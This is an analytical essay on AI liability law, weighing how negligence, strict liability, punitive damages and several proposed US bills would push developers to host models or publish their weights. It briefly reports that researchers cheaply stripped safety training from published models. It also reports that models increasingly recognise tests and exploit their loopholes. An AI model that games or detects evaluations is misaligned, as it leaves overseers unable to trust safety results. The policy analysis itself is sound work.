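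One reason to worry about rules that push every advanced model onto a hosted service is that a few companies would decide who may use the technology, for what and at what price. A government that controlled those companies could decide for everyone. Ramakrishnan notes that publishing weights might reduce monopoly power by spreading advanced capabilities beyond the big laboratories. It might also help authoritarian governments build better military and intelligence tools, so release doesn't necessarily spread power to people who will use it well.

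Published models are hard to oversee mainly because people can change them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, review several experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training. One team did this to a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. Another did it to a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service, where the developer can notice and stop such attempts.

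Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these experiments don't show how much it would cost to remove the safeguards from the newest models. Some published models, such as GLM-5.2, seem to have few safeguards.

Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model is little evidence of how safe altered copies are. A regulator who approved the model the hospital's attacker downloaded would not have tested the altered version he used. Toh and Jain would require a published model's safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, and would ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. The first proposal seems sensible for any model dangerous enough to need safeguards. The second would also stop independent researchers from examining the models that most need examining, unless the developer or a regulator gave them access. Toh and Jain do propose special access for auditors.

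### Do lawsuits discourage companies from looking?

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from testing. This argument applies to products of all kinds. Companies also have commercial reasons not to test, since bad results can damage their reputation.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI because so little counteracts it. American regulators can make chemical companies test their substances, investigate carmakers and demand recalls. AI developers face no comparable system. They also employ many of the people best able to understand the risks, so if they don't investigate, it's possible that nobody will.

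Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said much the same about nuclear operators. A developer could also lose a negligence case because it skipped a test, even if its competitors skip that test too. In 1932 an American court similarly found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio, although most tugs didn't have one.

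Who is right probably depends on the cost of fixing what the test finds. In the earlier invented example, a developer that hosted its model expected to pay $1.8 million under negligence, with a 20% chance that a court would find it careless. Suppose a cheap test would reveal a flaw responsible for the whole risk. If the flaw costs $1 million to fix, the developer should run the test and fix the flaw.

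Now suppose that the fix costs $8 million. If the developer has a record showing that it knew about the flaw and left it alone, the chance that it is found careless might rise to 60%, and its expected bill to $5.4 million. That is still less than the cost of the fix, so the developer wouldn't pay for it, even though the fix would have prevented $10 million of expected harm. The test would have added $3.6 million to the developer's expected liability without making anyone safer. A developer that suspects an expensive problem is therefore better off not looking, unless courts reliably punish it for not looking.

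Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $9 million whether or not it had tested, so it would test and pay for the $8 million fix. Ramakrishnan still considers strict liability a partial solution at best, partly because it makes evidence of causation more costly to the company. That objection seems weaker for a hosted model than for one that the developer publishes or that escapes from its offices, because the hosted model's logs may already show what happened.

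Hosting is therefore less open to oversight than it appears in the table. If a developer avoids running a test on a model released for download, someone else can run it. Outsiders can run only some tests on a hosted model, and none on a model that the developer has never made available to them, so a developer's reluctance to test does the most damage when it has the most control over access.

### Would compulsory testing and reporting help?

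If the law required developers to test for particular dangers, they could no longer protect themselves from liability by not looking. Ramakrishnan wants developers to have a duty to investigate, and government officials or independent firms to have the power to check that they do so properly. In 2024 he wrote that detailed safety regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind as dangerous capabilities emerged. He also suggests that legislatures could make a company pay extra damages if it loses a lawsuit over a harm it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose. He doubts this would be enough, because the prospect of paying damages is what discourages companies from looking.

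Compulsory tests would have to be reliable, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less so, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company can also follow the rules without learning much. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Paperwork alone would be less likely to satisfy inspectors who could choose some of the tests themselves and read the company's internal records.

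A duty to report known incidents, like a duty to warn, could discourage monitoring unless the law also set a minimum level of it, because a developer can report only what it notices. Lawmakers could encourage frank reports by barring their use in court, but victims would then lose useful evidence. A reasonable compromise might be to keep reports to a regulator confidential but let claimants obtain the underlying logs.

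These duties would be less effective for published models. A regulator could require tests before release, but afterwards no single company would know enough to report what people were doing with the copies. Websites that store models could report dangerous versions they found, and companies that run the models as services could report misuse by their customers. Nobody could report on the hospital's attacker, because he ran his own copy on rented machines.

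A company that hosts its model has records that an inspector could read, and it can switch the model off if a regulator orders it to. A liability rule that led companies to host their models would make this oversight possible, but someone outside the company would still need the right to inspect the records.

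## Which way would current proposals push developers?

None of the main American proposals on AI liability appears to have become law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. Most of the proposals respond to chatbots that harmed teenagers or agents that broke into other companies' systems, but they would still affect whether developers host a model or release it.

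Three of the proposals are detailed enough to compare closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any state could adopt, would impose strict liability for disasters. Its companion, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would apply products liability to advanced models. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim covering all AI systems.

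| Proposal | Who pays, and for what | Altered copies | Developer's main defence | Likely push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm bill | Companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, for 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Covered for foreseeable harm within five years of release | None based on care | Hosting if victims can trace the copies, release if they can't |
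| Products bill | Developers, distributors and companies that run the model, for any harm that product law covers | Covered unless the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the change | The model wasn't defective | Hosting |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for injury, property damage, financial loss or serious distress | No strict liability if the only cause was a change the developer neither authorised nor anticipated | It took reasonable care and the model wasn't defective | Slightly towards release |

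### Strict liability for disasters

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few laboratories keep the relevant decisions secret. The catastrophic harm bill would not require victims to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove whose model caused the disaster.

The bill probably wouldn't cover the attack on the hospital, which would be too small unless a court treated the hospital as critical infrastructure. It would cover the hypothetical attack that does $10 billion of damage. In that example, strict liability favours hosting once victims can trace more than 22.5% of the attacks that use released weights. They might well be able to, because the police would investigate a disaster far more thoroughly than an ordinary crime.

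However, the bill seems to treat released weights more leniently than hosted models. Its general rule covers all catastrophic harm from an advanced model, but a separate clause on released weights covers only harm that was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of release. A court might read the clause as an addition to the general rule, which would change little, but the institute's own summary presents it as a five-year period of liability. If a quarter of the expected harm from release would come after those five years, victims would have to trace 30% of attacks before hosting became cheaper than release.

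Limiting liability to foreseeable harm also weakens one of the main reasons for strict liability. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, developers should be liable even when nobody can prove that a dangerous capability was foreseeable, because they understand their systems best. Under the model bill, a company that hosted its model would face this liability, but one that published it might not. The five-year limit is easier to defend, since insurers can price a fixed period of risk more easily than an unlimited one.

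The bill also makes every large developer that contributed to a model liable for the whole of the harm, leaving them to divide the damages among themselves. This helps victims when one developer is bankrupt or abroad. But it could also reach a company that never released a model for download, because the bill counts developers whose models others have distilled as contributors. If someone harmed by Moonshot's model Kimi could prove the White House official's accusation that Moonshot distilled one of Anthropic's models, they might sue Anthropic, although a court could decide that Anthropic's contribution was too remote.

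Deaths and injuries count towards the thresholds if they happen within any twelve months, even if several of a developer's models caused them. A hundred suicides linked to one company's chatbots could therefore count as a catastrophe. A hosted service's logs would help lawyers build such a case, but a hundred deaths involving private copies of a downloaded model might never be connected. For this kind of harm, the bill probably gives developers a reason to release their models for download.

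It gives developers little reason to keep a model for internal use, because the general rule applies whether or not they have offered it to anyone. It also covers a parent company that manages the development or release of a subsidiary's models, so a lab couldn't easily avoid liability by using a shell company. But it exempts independent companies that run someone else's model as a service. If the hospital's attacker had rented access to a published model from such a company, the only business able to monitor his use would be exempt, though the hospital could still sue it for negligence.

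### A products bill that favours hosting

Under the companion products bill, an advanced model is a product even if the developer delivers it as a service. The bill doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, so the dead patient's family could use it. The company that published the weights couldn't blame the criminal's fine-tuning, because the bill doesn't excuse a developer for changes it knew or should have known the release would make possible. But under the European rules, a developer may benefit from failing to foresee such changes.

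The bill lists factors a court must consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including checks on users' identities, limits on use, monitoring, and the ability to intervene or withdraw the model. A company that publishes weights can do almost none of this once people have downloaded them. It can still point to careful testing and to safeguards that are hard to remove. Because the bill asks for precautions in proportion to the risk, a court might not find a fairly harmless model defective. A model that can break into hospital computer systems would be much harder to defend as a download than as a service.

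Developers would also have to keep records for six years, including logs of how the model behaved. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could hold that against it when deciding whether the model was defective. A strict court might apply this even to a company that published its model's weights and so never had logs from copies that other people ran privately. That would remove some of the advantage developers get from leaving no evidence, but only in claims by victims who already knew which model had harmed them.

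The bill would apply to harm that happened after it took effect, even if the developer had released the model years before. A company could shut down an old hosted model before that date but couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. The bill can't change decisions that developers have already made, but it shows them that the law may become stricter after an irreversible release, which is another reason to host a model and wait.

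The bill's definition of a manufacturer probably needs fixing, because it covers anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" an advanced model, however little they spent on training. A hobbyist who reposted an altered copy could face the same claims as the company that built the original. The catastrophic harm bill avoids this by also requiring a large training run.

### Punitive damages before the disaster

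Strict liability has little effect on a developer whose model could do more damage than the company is worth. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil therefore proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. If an accident shows that a model could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate, the developer would pay for that risk as well, even if it had not behaved outrageously.

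Suppose a company worth $50 billion offers a model with a weakness that has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company expects to pay only $500,000 because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million accident. If a court would add $950 million in punitive damages after that accident, the company's expected payment would rise by the missing $9.5 million, provided that victims could always trace the accident to the company.

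If victims could trace 90% of accidents with a hosted model and 20% with released weights, the expected punitive damages would be about $8.6 million for hosting and $1.9 million for release. Punitive damages would therefore push developers towards release, unless the accident were much more likely with released weights or courts also adjusted for traceability. In 1998, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed making this adjustment by dividing the damages by the chance that the injurer is held liable.

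In the earlier example of the $10 billion attack, this adjustment would raise the award to about $11.1 billion for a hosted model and $50 billion for released weights. The developer would then expect to pay $10 million for hosting and $40 million for release, which equals the expected harm from each. This is probably the most direct remedy for the bias towards release. But the $50 billion award would take everything the developer in the example owns, so a smaller company couldn't pay it in full and would still pay too little.

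Courts would have to base these awards on traceability figures that nobody has measured. The Constitution also limits the awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the $950 million award is 47.5 times the compensation. In 2007 it added that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, which makes it hard to charge a developer for attacks that nobody traced to it.

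### Making carelessness easier to prove

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule, but he would send cases of crime-like behaviour by a model to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This proposal borrows from products liability, under which a claimant can sometimes win by showing that a product malfunctioned, without identifying the flaw. The proposal would also cover a model that clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, such as an assistant that deleted a clinic's records when asked to tidy them.

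This rule would help victims of hosted models and escaped agents more than victims of altered copies. If a criminal has trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests, its later behaviour is weak evidence of how careful the original developer was. The patient's family would still have to persuade the jury that publishing the weights was careless.

Suppose that, in the $10 billion example, the rule raised a hosting developer's chance of being found negligent from 20% to 60%, the same as for release. Hosting would then cost $5.4 million and release $4.8 million. Ramakrishnan's rule could therefore undo the advantage he expects negligence to give hosting, unless courts were also strict about unjustified releases. The rule would at least make developers more careful with models they keep to themselves.

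In September 2026, senators were discussing a bill that would create a statutory duty of care. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The senators had not published the bill's text.

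A duty that covered only design might not settle whether a company can be careless in publishing a well-designed model. The power to block a release would matter more, since officials could use it before anyone had downloaded the weights. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it overrode ordinary injury claims too, and gave victims no claim of their own, developers would have less to fear from lawsuits however they offered their models. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a different draft in June that would preserve those claims (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

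### Other bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would help the hospital as well as the patient's family, because it covers financial loss. Developers would be liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, including when somebody misused the model in a foreseeable way. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. Developers would not be excused because someone else had retrained the model to stop refusing requests, since they know that people do this.

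The act slightly favours release because it bases the duty to warn on what the developer knew, or should have known, when the product left its control. A hosted model never leaves the developer's control, so the developer would have to update its warnings as new dangers emerged. A company that published the weights could argue that it needed to warn only about dangers that were foreseeable when it released them.

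The act would also make whoever runs a model liable in the developer's place when the developer can't pay or can't be reached. An American business that sold access to Kimi would then be liable for Moonshot's mistakes, which gives it a reason to test the model and watch its customers. But if a criminal ran his own copy, the liability would fall on him, which wouldn't help the hospital. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, though nobody could easily stop Americans from downloading the models of those who refused.

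On 7 October 2026 Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which covers harm that AI agents do to third parties (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The act's effect on release would depend on whether an agent counts as the developer's when a customer builds it from published weights and runs it himself. If the developer were liable only for agents on its own machines, it could avoid the law by publishing the model, much as New York's car finance companies switched to loans.

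Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have a separate bill on hacking by AI agents. Hawley said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Stanciuc describes it as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A developer can meet that standard by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data, which also works for models with published weights. The bill might therefore push developers towards less dangerous models more than towards either running them as a service or releasing them for download. However, defenders would also have weaker models.

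The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would reduce liability. A developer would be immune from civil suits if it published a technical description of its model, the instructions that shape its behaviour and its known failures, and updated them within 30 days of a change (VentureBeat, 2025). It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly. The immunity covers only professional use, such as a doctor using a model for diagnosis, so it wouldn't apply to the attack on the hospital.

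This bargain would probably have little effect on the choice between hosting and release, because it rewards disclosure rather than control, and developers can disclose equally well either way. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, objected that a company could keep its instructions secret by accepting liability, that 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much.

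The Trump administration seems to prefer lawsuits to new rules. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 10 October 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better. Bessent told Congress that for AI to be safe, it must be the case that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts told Bloomberg that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that nobody might be liable under current law when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

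If Congress left the law alone, developers would mainly face negligence claims, and courts would have to decide whether a developer owes any duty of care when it publishes a model's weights. That uncertainty gives developers another reason to host their models for now.

### Would the SAFE AI Act cover altered copies?

The sponsors' 19 November announcement of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, gives little support to critics' claim that the bill would make laboratories liable for altered versions of their models. The announcement describes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention damages for victims or altered copies (the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

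The sponsors released a discussion draft about two weeks later. Whether the critics are right about it depends on how it defines a model. If a cheaply fine-tuned copy counted as the same model, as it did under SB 1047, the original developer might have to guard against dangerous alterations. That duty would still be narrower than paying for any harm a stranger caused with the copy. A company could meet it by testing the model with its safeguards removed, and by not publishing the weights if the result was too dangerous.

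*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this draft with two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator to test advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Such a regulator would reduce the traceability problem, because it could stop a dangerous release without waiting for a victim to find out whose model had caused the harm.

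Lawsuits could still be useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal plan in which the evaluator couldn't block a model and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. It called for liability for severe harms, with no blanket immunity, as the backstop.

### Could lawmakers reduce the distortion?

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so one option is to make the developer of a dangerous model first explain why a hosted service or vetted access wouldn't bring most of the same benefits. Courts would then have to consider the release decision itself, which Weil doubts they would otherwise do. But the benefits of release are hard to predict, because they come from uses that other people find for the model. A large company could hire people to write a persuasive justification, while a university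 might give up on release. The duty should therefore apply only to models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests.

Courts could also require less proof of causation. If victims could show that an attacker had used some downloadable model, but not which one, each developer might pay according to its share of downloads. This would raise the cost of release. But a company that tested its model carefully would pay as much per download as one that released its model recklessly, so developers wouldn't gain by being careful. Victims also couldn't easily collect the Chinese developers' shares, and making American companies cover them would punish those companies for models they didn't build.

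With staged release, a developer could offer a model first to defenders, then to the public as a service, and publish the weights only if nothing went badly wrong. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an incentive for something similar, and is one of the few proposals that would deliberately push developers towards release. Laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. To get it, they would have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

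A trial period as a hosted service would reveal common faults and give defenders time to fix their systems. It would reveal much less about what criminals could do with the safeguards removed, because the developer would be monitoring use and the safeguards would still be in place. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model that wasn't ready. It would be safer to reward developers for completing each stage without guaranteeing the last one.

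A compensation fund like the one for vaccines would pay victims who couldn't identify the model. In the invented example, a levy of $10 million for hosting and $40 million for release would match the expected harm of each. A flat levy of $25 million would raise the same total from one hosted model and one released model, but give neither developer a reason to choose the safer option. Nobody yet has the accident records needed to set the two rates accurately. American developers would also pay for attacks that used foreign models, unless the government contributed. For now, a fund therefore seems better at compensating people than at making developers careful.

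Finally, lawmakers could exempt people who neither knew of a danger nor controlled the model. This would protect a volunteer who reposts a small model, and a website operator who stores thousands of models and removes the dangerous ones after learning of them. To keep developers from qualifying by avoiding tests and giving up control, lawmakers could treat a developer as knowing whatever reasonable tests would have revealed, and treat the decision to publish as an exercise of control. They would still have to specify which tests are reasonable for a hobbyist and which for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.
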